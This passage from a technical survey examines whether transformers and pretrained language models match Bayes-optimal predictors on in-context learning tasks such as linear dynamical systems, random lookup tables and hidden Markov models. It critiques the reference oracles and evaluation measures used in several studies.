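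A better reference would have to estimate the transition matrix F as well as the state. Akram and Vikalo describe one, the dual Kalman filter, which alternates between the two estimates. They argue that a transformer could carry out its operations, but the filter in their comparison uses the true F.

The other two conditions are weaker evidence of inference than they seem. Akram and Vikalo suggest that the transformer may infer the missing noise covariances, but a rough guess can work almost as well. Suppose a filter for the random walk runs with the measurement noise variance wrongly set to twice the process noise variance. Its gain settles at 0.5 instead of 0.618, and its expected squared error rises only from 2.62 to 2.67. A transformer that used typical noise levels from training would lose little accuracy in such a case.

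When the observation rows are missing as well, no learner can do better than always predicting zero, because the next row has mean zero and is independent of everything in the prompt. The whole rise in error therefore comes from the missing information. In the experiments by Balim and colleagues, the observation matrix was fixed, so past outputs were informative and autoregression worked. Here the row changes at every step and no fixed weighting of past outputs predicts the next one, which may be why a missing F increased the error so much more.

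### A reference that has to learn the system

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) used a system simple enough for the Bayes-optimal predictor to have an exact formula. The state is a vector of five numbers, the predictor observes it directly, and there is no noise. At each step, an orthogonal matrix U rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. They drew U uniformly from all 5×5 orthogonal matrices.

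Their reference predictor doesn't know U. It estimates the matrix from the states so far:

Û = [x₁ … xᵢ] [x₀ … xᵢ₋₁]⁺

The ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that don't have one. The prediction for the next state is Û xᵢ.

The pseudoinverse prediction is optimal because it is the posterior mean of the next state. The current state splits into a part in the span of the earlier states and a part perpendicular to that span. The observed steps determine exactly how U acts on the first part. U must send the second part somewhere perpendicular to the known outputs, and under a uniform distribution every such direction is as likely as its opposite. The unknown part of the next state therefore averages to zero, which is what the pseudoinverse predicts for it.

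The argument holds only if U can include a reflection. After four independent steps, there is only one direction left for which U's action is unknown, and U can send it to either of two opposite places. Only one of these makes U a rotation, so if Daniels and colleagues had used only rotations, an ideal learner could have ruled out the other and predicted perfectly one step earlier than the pseudoinverse.

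The average squared length of the state is 1, which gives these expected squared errors:

| Entry in the sequence | Pseudoinverse | Oracle that knows U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 7 onward | 0 | 0 |

Even a perfect learner would show large gaps from the oracle on entries 2 to 6. The transformer's errors on early entries closely matched those of the pseudoinverse, so its Bayes gap there was small. At the end of the 251-entry context, its median squared error was about 0.0002. The oracle and the pseudoinverse both have zero error by then, so the Bayes gap equals the transformer's entire error. Daniels and colleagues note that this error is near the practical limit of a transformer's numerical precision.

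Daniels and colleagues trained the transformer on a library of 40,000 sequences, each with a fixed matrix and starting state. A learner that memorized the library could recognize a training sequence from its first entry and predict the rest without error. The transformer instead matched the pseudoinverse on new systems, as the regression transformers with large pools matched ridge regression. Its error on new systems eventually stopped falling and it showed signs of overfitting, so they used an earlier checkpoint.

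A further experiment exposed a failure that the comparison on single sequences couldn't detect. In training, Daniels and colleagues interleaved segments from several systems and labeled each segment with its system. When a system resumed, the transformer used the label to predict the first state, but then mostly used that state to identify the system. A wrong label hardly affected its later predictions. The researchers then made two systems resume with the same first state, so that only the label could distinguish them. The transformer's median squared error on the second state rose from about 0.01 to about 1, although a learner that used the label could have predicted that state exactly.

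### Gaps that come from the architecture

Some Bayes gaps remain however long the prompt is, because the network can't carry out the necessary calculation. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) proved this for a class of single-layer linear transformers in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*. Linear attention omits the softmax, which in ordinary attention turns scores into weights that sum to one. The systems have an observed state and noise, as in the one-coefficient example. Error is measured as the worst-case squared distance from the prediction of an oracle that knows the true coefficient. The error caused by having to infer the coefficient from the prompt disappears as the prompt grows, but the error of these transformers stays above a fixed positive level.

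The difficulty is essentially one of division. Least squares estimates the coefficient as

(average of xₜ xₜ₋₁) / (average of xₜ₋₁²)

With a noise variance of 1 and a coefficient of 0.5, the average product of consecutive states approaches 0.67 and the average squared state approaches 1.33. With a coefficient of 0.9, they approach 4.74 and 5.26. Dividing the first average by the second recovers the coefficient, but a single linear layer can't do this division. It can only compute the averages and multiply them by constants learned in training. Multiplying the first average by 0.75 gives the correct 0.5 in the first case, but 3.55 instead of 0.9 in the second. In regression with independent inputs, the average squared input is about the same in every long prompt, so one constant can work for every task.

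Vladarean and colleagues' result for noisy outputs is consistent with this. They proved that the best single linear layer that looks back one step performs one step of gradient descent from zero on the autoregression. That step also multiplies the average product by a fixed constant. For windows of two to four outputs, their trained layers resembled a more efficient iterative method, preconditioned conjugate gradient, but they have not proved what the optimum is. Their account of how deep transformers match the Kalman filter therefore remains a hypothesis.

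Deeper networks can approximate the division through repeated steps. Cole and colleagues construct a linear transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the prompt length T, and its squared error falls roughly as log(T)/T. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Whether a fixed depth would be enough is an open question.

Akram and Vikalo varied the depth of a transformer 512 units wide and tested it on a nonlinear system with two state variables. They compared its predictions with those of a particle filter, which represents the possible hidden states by many random samples. The mean squared difference was 0.99 with one layer, 0.23 with two, 0.11 with four, and 0.034 with either eight or 16. The one-layer model's predictions were closest to those of stochastic gradient descent, which ignores the dynamics.

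Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, claim that selective state-space models reach an optimum that linear transformers do not. A selective state-space model, such as Mamba, carries a running state through the sequence and uses each input to help determine how much of the old state to keep. Zhang and Xing trained a one-layer selective model and a one-layer linear transformer, each with about 4,000 parameters. As they added training tasks, the selective model's excess error over a "Bayes-optimal oracle" fell nearly to zero, while the linear transformer's levelled off at a higher value.

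This oracle is given the distribution from which Zhang and Xing drew the systems, but not the matrices of the current one. It samples 1,000 systems that are plausible given the observations, runs a Kalman filter for each and averages the predictions. It therefore approximates the Bayes-optimal predictor, and a model's excess error over it is a Bayes gap, which excludes the unavoidable error from having to infer the matrices. The linear transformer's plateau is thus a shortcoming of that model. Comparing the model with the ordinary Kalman filter could not have shown this as directly.

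The result doesn't extend to full transformers. The linear transformer had no positional encoding, so its single layer had no information about the order of earlier observations. The theoretical comparison uses an even weaker substitute, a regularized average of all past observations. If the outputs fluctuate around zero, this average settles near zero and becomes uninformative, however long the prompt is.

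Zhang and Xing assert in an appendix that softmax attention has the same limitation, but they don't prove it, and they leave tests of full transformers to later work. Two other results count against the assertion. Goel and Bartlett (2024), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, proved that one softmax attention layer can approximate the filter to any accuracy at every time step, if it receives its own earlier state estimates as input. Their construction builds the matrices of a known system into the weights, so it doesn't show that attention can infer an unknown system. The 12-layer transformer of Balim and colleagues had to infer the system. With correlated noise, which Zhang and Xing's theory predicts transformers will handle badly, it outperformed a filter that didn't account for the correlation.

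The optimality theorem for selective models assumes a sufficiently expressive network, unlimited training tasks and training that finds the global optimum. Under those conditions ordinary training leads any architecture to the Bayes-optimal predictor, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer selective models to transformers. The experimental evidence that selective models do better comes only from small models. In a second test, on text-like sequences with discrete hidden states, a small Mamba model also beat a transformer of similar size. This transformer did have positional information, but it had only one attention layer.

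## Random lookup tables: what a near-exact match says about the mechanism

For most of the linear systems above, researchers had no exact formula for the Bayes-optimal prediction. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, chose tasks that have one and trained small transformers that matched it to within a few thousandths of a bit. They conclude that the transformers perform Bayesian inference. The Bayes gap is tiny, but that doesn't establish how the transformers compute their predictions, because networks that compute in different ways can make the same ones.

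### Crossing out used outputs

The main task is a random one-to-one table, which pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. A sequence reveals the pairs one at a time, and the model has to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. An oracle that knows the table has zero loss. A learner that knows only that the table is one-to-one can rule out the outputs that have already appeared, but has no reason to prefer any of the others. With V outputs, its uncertainty at step k is therefore

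log₂(V − k + 1) bits.

| Step | Outputs still possible | Ideal uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 19 | 4.25 |
| 11 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |

The first ten pairs together reduce uncertainty about the next output by one bit, and the nineteenth pair alone reduces it by another bit. Over a whole table, the ideal learner's total loss is 61.1 bits higher than the oracle's. This difference is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible tables, and all of it comes from having to learn which table is in use.

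The transformer had 2.67 million parameters and trained on at most about 10 million of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible tables. On 2,000 unseen tables, its uncertainty differed from the ideal by 0.003 bits on average. In a separate comparison of architectures, the difference was 0.007 bits.

A model can match the oracle's uncertainty and still predict the wrong outputs. At step 11, a model that spread its probability evenly over the ten *used* outputs would have the right uncertainty, 3.32 bits, but would always be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions. For new inputs, the Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.00082 nats, or 0.0012 bits. The total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two predictions equal, was 0.027. When an input repeated, so that the model only had to look up its output, both measures were close to zero.

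### Tracking a hidden state

In the second task, each sequence comes from a hidden Markov model. A hidden state moves at random among five values and emits one of five symbols at each step. Each sequence has its own transition and emission probabilities, which Agarwal and colleagues put at the start of the prompt, so the transformer has to track the state but not learn the system, as in Akram and Vikalo's test with nothing withheld. The ideal predictor keeps a probability for each state, uses the transition probabilities to update them for the next step, and reweights them when the next symbol arrives.

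On sequences of 20 symbols, the training length, the transformer's average error in uncertainty was 0.000075 bits. It rose smoothly to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50. The full distributions were also close, with a reported divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018. These two figures are inconsistent, because Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance at that divergence to at most 0.015 under any common definition. Either figure would still indicate a close match, but the paper's word "exact" is too strong.

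Agarwal and colleagues also trained other architectures, including an LSTM (a recurrent network with learned gates) and an MLP (a feed-forward network with neither attention nor memory). They added a recall task to these comparisons, in which the model sees 16 cue-target pairs and must then give the target for a cue.

| Network | Tables: error (bits) | Hidden states: error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
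|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | About chance |

Agarwal and colleagues interpret the results as a list of operations that each architecture can carry out. In their interpretation, for example, the LSTM can accumulate evidence about a fixed table but can't update beliefs about a changing state. The ranking of Mamba above the transformer on hidden states is doubtful, because the transformer in that comparison had about 650 times the error of the main transformer, which was almost the same size. They also acknowledge that the results describe what each network learned under one training procedure, not the limits of its architecture.

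### When the kind of table is also unknown

In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), the learner has to infer what kind of table it faces, much as the regression learners had to infer a function family. The tables are over the numbers 0 to 15. Half are rotations, which add the same number to every input and wrap around at 16, and the other half are arbitrary one-to-one tables.

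There are 16 rotations, but about 2 × 10¹³ one-to-one tables. The first pair always fits exactly one rotation, so it gives no evidence about whether the table is a rotation. If the second pair fits the same rotation, the odds in favour of a rotation rise to 15 to 1, because an arbitrary table would produce that output one time in 15. A third matching pair raises the odds to 210 to 1. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the ideal uncertainty, and one with 25 million came within 0.008 bits.

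Dalal and colleagues then gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence and listed the meanings at the start. Renaming symbols doesn't change the probabilities under Bayes' rule, so an ideal learner that can read the list does as well as before. The small transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits. A predictor that rules out used outputs but ignores rotations would have an error of 1.275 bits on this mix of tables, so the transformer had apparently learned nothing about rotations. Increasing its size to 316 million parameters lowered the error only to 1.17 bits. When the symbols had unfamiliar names that stayed the same in every sequence, the error was just 0.009 bits, so the difficulty comes from the changing meanings.

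When the special tables consisted of swaps, in which 3 leads to 9 and 9 leads back to 3, the error was about 0.01 bits with or without renaming. To recognize a swap, a network only has to find the current input among the earlier outputs, whatever the symbols mean. Dalal and colleagues suggest that a single attention head could do this, but they did not look for one. Transformers failed to detect tables of the form *ax* + *b* (with wrap-around at 17) even with ordinary numbers, and the error was still about 1.1 bits with 25 million parameters.

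These failures count against the idea that transformers learn a general procedure for applying Bayes' rule. Such a procedure would need only the probabilities of the data under each kind of table. Training seems instead to find a separate calculation for each task, and sometimes doesn't find one. The failures don't show that the successful networks weren't Bayesian on their own tasks, because Dalal and colleagues trained a new network for each condition. When they carried one network over from ordinary numbers to changing meanings, its error rose from 0.008 to 1.42 bits, which is worse than that of a predictor that ignores rotations.

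On the swap task, five language models, including GPT-4o, had errors ranging from 0.55 to 1.07 bits. The prompt described the function only as one-to-one, while the reference assumed that half of the tables were made of swaps. Some of the error may therefore come from different priors.

### The case for Bayesian inference

Agarwal and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the match holds where a cruder method would probably fail. There are too many tables to memorize. The match also holds for single sequences: the transformer's uncertainty about the hidden state rises and falls with the symbols it has seen. An average could hide errors in individual cases. For example, at step 11 of the table task, a model with an uncertainty of 2.82 bits on half the tables and 3.82 on the rest would have the ideal average of 3.32. Agarwal and colleagues average the absolute errors, so opposite errors can't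 cancel.

A close match is more informative when the ideal predictor does badly, because two competent predictors will agree on easy cases however they work. *Universal priors* (2026) applied this idea to a statistical estimation problem by selecting a short list of possible priors on which the Bayes-optimal estimator did not do uniformly well, then comparing a transformer with that estimator. The difference between them was much smaller than the estimator's excess loss, so the transformer also reproduced the estimator's mistakes.

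The networks' internals also provide evidence. Removing any one layer of the table transformer raised its error more than tenfold, and removing one particular attention head in the first layer severely damaged its performance. In later layers, attention narrowed to the candidates that were still possible. Toward the end of training, the attention outputs formed a smooth curve ordered by the ideal uncertainty. Mamba's internal states on the hidden Markov task formed five clusters, one for each hidden state.

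Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. On new inputs, the ideal uncertainty in the table task depends only on the step number, so a curve ordered by uncertainty is also ordered by position. Agarwal and colleagues report that the first layer represents different symbols by nearly perpendicular vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.052, against 0.082 for random vectors. But independent random vectors in 192 dimensions should average about 0.058, so the symbol vectors are only slightly closer to perpendicular than random ones. The clusters are better evidence, because the most likely hidden state depends on the symbols as well as position.

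### Same predictions, different computations

A learner could solve the table task by keeping a weight for each of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tables and removing those that conflict with the data. It could also keep a list of the outputs it has seen and divide its probability equally among the rest. When no input repeats, the second method doesn't use the inputs, but it gives the same predictions as the first, so no test on these sequences can distinguish them. The learner can't have memorized an answer for each of so many tables, but it could still be using a short rule that works for all of them.

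Whether the shortcut counts as Bayesian inference depends on the definition. The Laplace predictor for coins is a similar shortcut, since it adds one to each of two counts and never lists the possible biases. Wei (2025), in *Bayes-filtered transformers*, calls a transformer that reaches the ideal predictions "Bayesian by construction", even if it never represents a posterior explicitly. In one passage, Agarwal and colleagues likewise limit their claim to the function that the transformer computes. The experiments support that claim well, but give much less support to their stronger claim that the layers carry out Bayesian updating in three stages.

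*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes an older version of this distinction, from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and basic operations. The difference matters because, in the architecture comparison, the transformer, Mamba and the LSTM all came within about 0.01 bits of the ideal on tables, although they store and retrieve information in different ways.

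*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an extreme case. For any recurrent network and any chosen delay between input and output, it constructs a feed-forward network that behaves identically at that delay. No amount of input-output testing can distinguish the two. But in one four-unit example, recording a single internal unit gave 20-to-1 odds in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials.

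Two methods that agree on the training distribution may still differ elsewhere, as the coin predictors did when the bias changed at unfamiliar times. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, trained a second hidden Markov transformer without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length, small enough to look like a near-exact match, but 1.79 bits at 50 symbols, where the full transformer's error was 0.029 bits. The full transformer's better result is evidence that it learned a step it can repeat, though the slow growth of its error means the step is not exact.

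The choice of test inputs also matters, because several algorithms can solve the same random sequences. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) built five sets of sequences to test such algorithms separately, including copying an earlier fact and applying an algebraic rule. For the tables, an experimenter could show the same output twice. A network that tracks used outputs would then count one more remaining candidate than a network that relies on the step number. This would reveal more about the shortcut, but it wouldn't test Bayes' rule, because a repeated output is impossible under the prior and the rule gives no answer for impossible data.

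### Comparing internal states

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared both the computations and the behaviour of trained LSTMs with those of Bayes-optimal predictors and agents. They trained the LSTMs on ten prediction tasks, including coin flips, and on four tasks that required choosing between two sources of reward. The LSTMs' behaviour was almost exactly Bayes-optimal.

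To compare the internal states of the LSTM and the ideal predictor, Mikulik and colleagues used the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns every state of the second into a state of the first, so that the two stay in step and give the same outputs. For coin flips, the ideal predictor's state is the number of heads and tails so far. The researchers trained a small network to translate LSTM states into ideal states, and another to do the reverse. They then checked whether the translated states were accurate and still led to the right outputs.

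The ideal predictors simulated the LSTMs well, but the LSTMs did not always simulate the ideal predictors. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the LSTMs kept unnecessary information. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the ideal predictor has one state for both. If an LSTM has a different state for each, no translation from the counts can always recover the LSTM's state. The LSTM can still predict correctly, but its internal state isn't just the pair of counts.

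Untrained networks were an important control. On the reward tasks, translations of their states were often about as accurate as translations of trained networks' states. A large random network tends to give every input history its own internal state, so a flexible translator can work out the counts from the state. Recovering a quantity from a network's states therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

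Interventions provide stronger evidence because they test whether changing the internal quantity changes the predictions as the theory implies. Gibson and colleagues did this by replacing a Markov-chain transformer's summary of its sequence with a different one. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) also used interventions and concluded that small transformers map a shared internal measure of belief to Bayesian posteriors in different contexts, but it cautions that the results don't transfer directly to large models.

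*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) recovers a transformer's implied beliefs from the text it generates. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, the ideal posterior for the probability of a one has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18. The probabilities implied by the transformer's continuations followed this posterior, and without a prompt they followed the uniform prior. This method tests the whole distribution of beliefs instead of one prediction, but because it relies only on outputs, it can't show how the network computes them.

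### Do transformers run gradient descent in their activations?

A long-running dispute about regression shows how hard it is to identify an algorithm even with access to the weights. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a transformer does something equivalent as it reads a prompt, with its activations changing from layer to layer while its weights stay fixed.

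The simplest case is exact. For linear regression on N examples, one step of gradient descent from zero, with step size η, gives the prediction

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

for a new input x. A linear attention layer compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up stored values in proportion to the matches. If the stored values are the outputs yᵢ, it computes the same sum.

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that training finds this solution. A trained layer's predictions, and the way they changed with the input, almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step. The algorithms could still differ, so the researchers ran further tests. Averaging the trained and hand-built weights, after a rescaling, gave a layer that worked as well as either original. The trained layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. This is strong evidence that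 a single linear layer learns to take a gradient step. That algorithm is clearly not Bayes-optimal here, since the ten noise-free examples determined all ten unknown weights and one gradient step could not recover them.

The evidence is less clear for deeper networks, which outperformed ordinary gradient descent with as many steps as the network had layers. Von Oswald and colleagues matched these networks with a modified method that also transforms the inputs at each step. For five layers, this method had ten additional parameters to tune, and averaging the two sets of weights no longer worked. A method with that many adjustable parameters can fit a network's behaviour even if the network works differently.

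*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compared a transformer's error after each layer with the error of different algorithms after each step. The transformer's error fell much faster than gradient descent's and resembled that of iterative Newton, which roughly squares the remaining error at each step. Three such steps can reduce an error of 1/2 to 1/256, while a method that halves the error needs seven. The paper claims only that transformers approximate some method of this faster type, because several such methods could produce similar error curves.

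These findings don't necessarily conflict with a Bayesian description, because a network's answer can be Bayesian even if the network computes it by gradient descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that gradient descent can, with limited computation, approximate ridge regression, the Bayes-optimal method in the Gaussian case. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, construct a transformer that uses gradient descent to approximate the mean and variance of the Bayes-optimal prediction.

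Here too, average error hides differences that appear on unusual inputs. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites 2024 work on regression prompts designed to cause errors. Prompts that caused errors in one transformer often did not do so in a classical algorithm, or even in another transformer trained from a different random start. Networks that learn the same task can therefore compute different functions outside the usual range of inputs.

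Results from regression may also not apply to language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the regression networks were trained on the same kind of task they were tested on, while a language model learns from ordinary text. They showed LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders, and its predictions varied with the order. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, so the model can't be doing exactly that. The same argument would rule out Bayesian inference under a prior that treats the order of examples as irrelevant. But order carries information in ordinary text, so even an ideal predictor trained on text could respond to it.

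## Language models on hidden Markov models: choosing the right oracle

Most of the experiments so far tested transformers on the kind of task they were trained on. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead tested ready-made language models from the Qwen and Llama families, with no further training, on sequences of symbols from random processes with hidden states. It reports that the models' accuracy approaches the "theoretical optimum". The paper's reference predictor knows the true parameters of each process, but it isn't the best predictor of the next symbol.

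### Predicting from a hidden state

These processes are hidden Markov models, like those in the hidden-state task of the previous section. One table gives the probability of each next state given the current one, and another gives the probability of each symbol given the state that emits it.

Suppose a hidden Markov model has two states, equally likely at the start. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9. State 1 emits A 80 percent of the time and B otherwise, and state 2 does the reverse.

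The best predictor that knows both tables is the forward filter, which keeps a probability for each state, much as the Kalman filter keeps an estimate of a continuous one. If the first symbol is A, the filter multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state emits A. This gives 0.4 and 0.1, which it rescales to 0.8 and 0.2. It then applies the transition table, so the probability that the next state is state 1 becomes

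0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Finally, it averages over both states to get the probability that the next symbol is A:

0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

The filter is an oracle because it has the two tables. A language model has to learn them from the symbols while also tracking the state. With eight states and eight symbols, the tables contain 112 free probabilities.

### The likeliest path is not the best prediction

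Dai and colleagues used a different oracle, the Viterbi algorithm, which dates from 1967. It finds the most probable path of hidden states for a sequence of symbols, keeping only the best path to each state at each step. According to the paper's appendix, they took the final state of the most probable path and used the true tables to calculate the next symbol's probabilities from that state alone.

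This ignores the chance that the process is in another state. Suppose there are three possible current states, and each one determines the next symbol:

| Current state | Probability | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | A |
| 2 | 0.3 | B |
| 3 | 0.3 | B |

A predictor that uses only the most likely state predicts A and is right 40 percent of the time. The forward filter adds up each symbol's probability across states, so it predicts B and is right 60 percent of the time.

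Viterbi can also choose the wrong state. If one path with probability 0.4 ends in state 1, and two paths with probability 0.3 each end in state 2, the process is more likely to be in state 2. Viterbi picks state 1 because it compares single paths.

Dai and colleagues reason that Viterbi's performance is the theoretical optimum because it has the true parameters, but a predictor can have the true parameters and still use them badly. A forward filter that uses all the preceding symbols would have been the right oracle, but the paper restricts its forward-filter baseline to the last few symbols to study the effect of limited memory.

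A model's measured gap to Viterbi is therefore

learning cost + Bayes gap − (Viterbi's loss − forward filter's loss).

The last term can make a model look closer to optimal than it is. In the three-state example, a model with 40 percent accuracy would match Viterbi but still be 20 percentage points below the forward filter.

The two oracles nearly agree when recent symbols make the current state almost certain. The label "theoretical optimum" is therefore approximately right for processes whose symbols clearly indicate the state, but it can be wrong when noisy symbols leave several states plausible.

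### How close the language models came

Dai and colleagues tested 234 hidden Markov models with between 2 and 64 states and between 2 and 64 symbols. For each, they generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols and measured next-symbol accuracy after contexts of 4 to 2,048 symbols. They counted a language model as converged when its accuracy was at least 95 percent of Viterbi's and within 2.5 percentage points of it.

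Besides the number of states and symbols, the experiments varied two main properties, entropy and mixing. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next state is given the current one, or the symbol given the state. Mixing describes how quickly information about the current state becomes useless. It depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition table, λ₂. In the two-state example, λ₂ is 0.8, so the filter's belief in state 1 went from 0.3 above one half to 0.24 above one step later. With λ₂ = 0.5 this gap halves at every step, but with λ₂ = 0.99 it takes 69 steps to halve.

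The language models converged reliably when entropy was low and mixing was fast. Accuracy usually rose with context length and then levelled off. Higher entropy and slower mixing generally delayed convergence, and some gaps remained at 2,048 symbols. Qwen2.5-7B improved only gradually on a process with 16 states and a transition entropy of 3.5 bits, where the maximum is 4, and it never matched Viterbi's accuracy. A gap also remained with 16 states and λ₂ = 0.95.

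The seven models performed similarly, although the smallest were somewhat worse. Whether the symbols were letters, digits or punctuation marks made little difference to the final accuracy.

These results don't establish how close the models came to the best possible predictor. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, addresses this by using the forward filter as its oracle. The group tested 12 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 processes, each with four hidden states, and extended the context to 4,096 symbols.

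Language models still generally approached the oracle as the context grew, so the main finding doesn't depend on Viterbi's weakness, at least for four-state processes. Results varied by model, with Qwen models converging most consistently. The Llama and Gemma models usually converged but had larger gaps at high entropy. The two OLMo models got worse beyond about 1,000 symbols, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped sharply at 4,096. Dai and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities to cover only the symbols in use, so the 2026 scores don't penalize a model for expecting other text.

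### What accuracy hides

Accuracy depends only on which symbol a predictor ranks first. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.9, and a model gives it 0.51. The model and the oracle both predict A and are right 90 percent of the time, but the model's log loss is about half a bit per symbol higher because it hasn't learned how predictable the sequence is.

Both papers therefore also compare the full distributions, using the Hellinger distance:

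distance = √[½ Σ (√p − √q)²]

Here p and q are the probabilities that two predictors give to the same symbol. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no symbols in common. In the example above it is 0.32.

In the 2025 experiments, the distance between the language models' predictions and the true distribution fell steadily with longer contexts in most settings, and it fell faster than a small recurrent network's. This is better evidence of learning than accuracy alone, because a model that found only the most common symbol in each situation could be accurate but would still be far from the true distribution.

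A small distance doesn't guarantee good accuracy, though. If the true probabilities of A and B are 0.51 and 0.49, a model that reverses them is only 0.014 away, yet it always chooses the less likely symbol. Dai and colleagues found that the simpler baselines were sometimes close to the true distribution but had poor accuracy.

Some baselines had a smaller distance than Viterbi, which the paper attributes to chance. Viterbi's overconfidence is a more likely explanation. In the three-state example, the correct probabilities are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, but Viterbi gives A a probability of 1, which is a distance of 0.61 from the correct distribution. A predictor that ignores the sequence and gives each symbol a probability of one half is 0.07 away. More test sequences wouldn't remove this difference.

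Log loss would be the most useful measure for separating the parts of a gap, because the excess over the oracle splits exactly into learning cost and Bayes gap. Hellinger distances don't split this way, but they do bound the extra log loss from below. A prediction at distance h from the correct distribution has an extra log loss of at least 2h² nats, so a distance of 0.1 adds at least 0.029 bits per symbol.

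### What the remaining gap contains

A small gap after 2,048 symbols doesn't show that a model learns quickly. The learning cost shrinks as the context grows, so even an inefficient learner can end up close to the oracle. A process with four states and four symbols has 24 free probabilities. If the growth law for continuous parameters applies, the ideal learner's excess loss is about 12/t nats on the next symbol after t symbols. Compare it with a learner that needs ten times as much data:

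| Symbols seen | Ideal learner's excess loss | Slow learner's excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 bits | 0.87 bits |
| 2,048 | 0.008 bits | 0.085 bits |

Both gaps are small by the end, and measuring accuracy could make them look even smaller. Comparing learning speeds would require the whole curve and a learner that also starts without the tables.

The opposite mistake is to treat a large gap as a failure of the language model. Dai and colleagues argue that poor results at high entropy and with slow mixing reflect fundamental limits, since Viterbi also does badly there, with accuracy barely above chance at the highest entropies. This shows only that the next symbol is hard to predict even with the true tables. That difficulty affects both predictors, so it can't explain why one does worse than the other.

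Having to learn the task from context can explain the gap to the oracle. Suppose a coin lands on one side 52 percent of the time, and a learner doesn't know which. An oracle that knows the side always picks it and is right 52 percent of the time. The learner's best strategy is to pick the side that has come up more often. After 100 flips, this is the right side only about 66 percent of the time, so the learner's accuracy is 50.6 percent, an unavoidable gap of 1.4 percentage points. If the coin landed on one side 90 percent of the time, the learner would almost certainly know which side after 100 flips, and the gap would almost disappear.

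High-entropy processes resemble the first coin, but with many more unknowns. A process with 16 states and 16 symbols has 480 free probabilities, so a sequence of 2,048 symbols provides only about four symbols for each. Slow mixing leaves a learner with too few state changes. In an eight-state process with λ₂ = 0.99 that moves to each of the other states equally often, the state changes only about 18 times in 2,048 steps, which is too few to estimate 56 transition probabilities well.

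Much of the gap in these settings may therefore come from having to learn the tables. The exact share is unknown because neither paper computes a Bayes-optimal predictor that starts without them. The 2026 results fit this explanation reasonably well. With 4,096 symbols to learn from and only four states, having to learn the tables should add little to the gap, and for Qwen3-8B Dai and colleagues found no clear relation between entropy and the remaining gap. The gap did increase slightly with the number of distinct symbols, which also increases the number of probabilities to learn.

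In 2025, Dai and colleagues found that accuracy curves had nearly the same shape for 4, 8 and 16 states when entropy was held constant as a share of its maximum. This result is harder to explain, because an ideal learner should need more data for larger tables. Accuracy may be too coarse to show the difference, or the language models may not be estimating the tables at all.

### Comparison with other learners

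A learner that sees only the symbols is a fairer baseline than an oracle. One such learner is Baum-Welch, the standard method for fitting hidden Markov models. It starts with random transition and emission probabilities, uses them to estimate how likely each state and transition was at every step, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. It can get stuck in a poor solution, so the result depends on the starting point.

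An n-gram model predicts the next symbol by counting what followed the last n − 1 symbols earlier in the sequence. Spectral learning estimates how often single symbols, pairs and triples occur, then uses matrix algebra to turn these frequencies into a rule for updating predictions. It never recovers the original transition and emission tables, so learning theorists call it improper.

| Learner | Result in 2025 | Result in 2026 |
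|---|---|---|
| Baum-Welch, told the number of states | Slow and often unreliable | Accurate even on short contexts, but less stable with noisy symbols |
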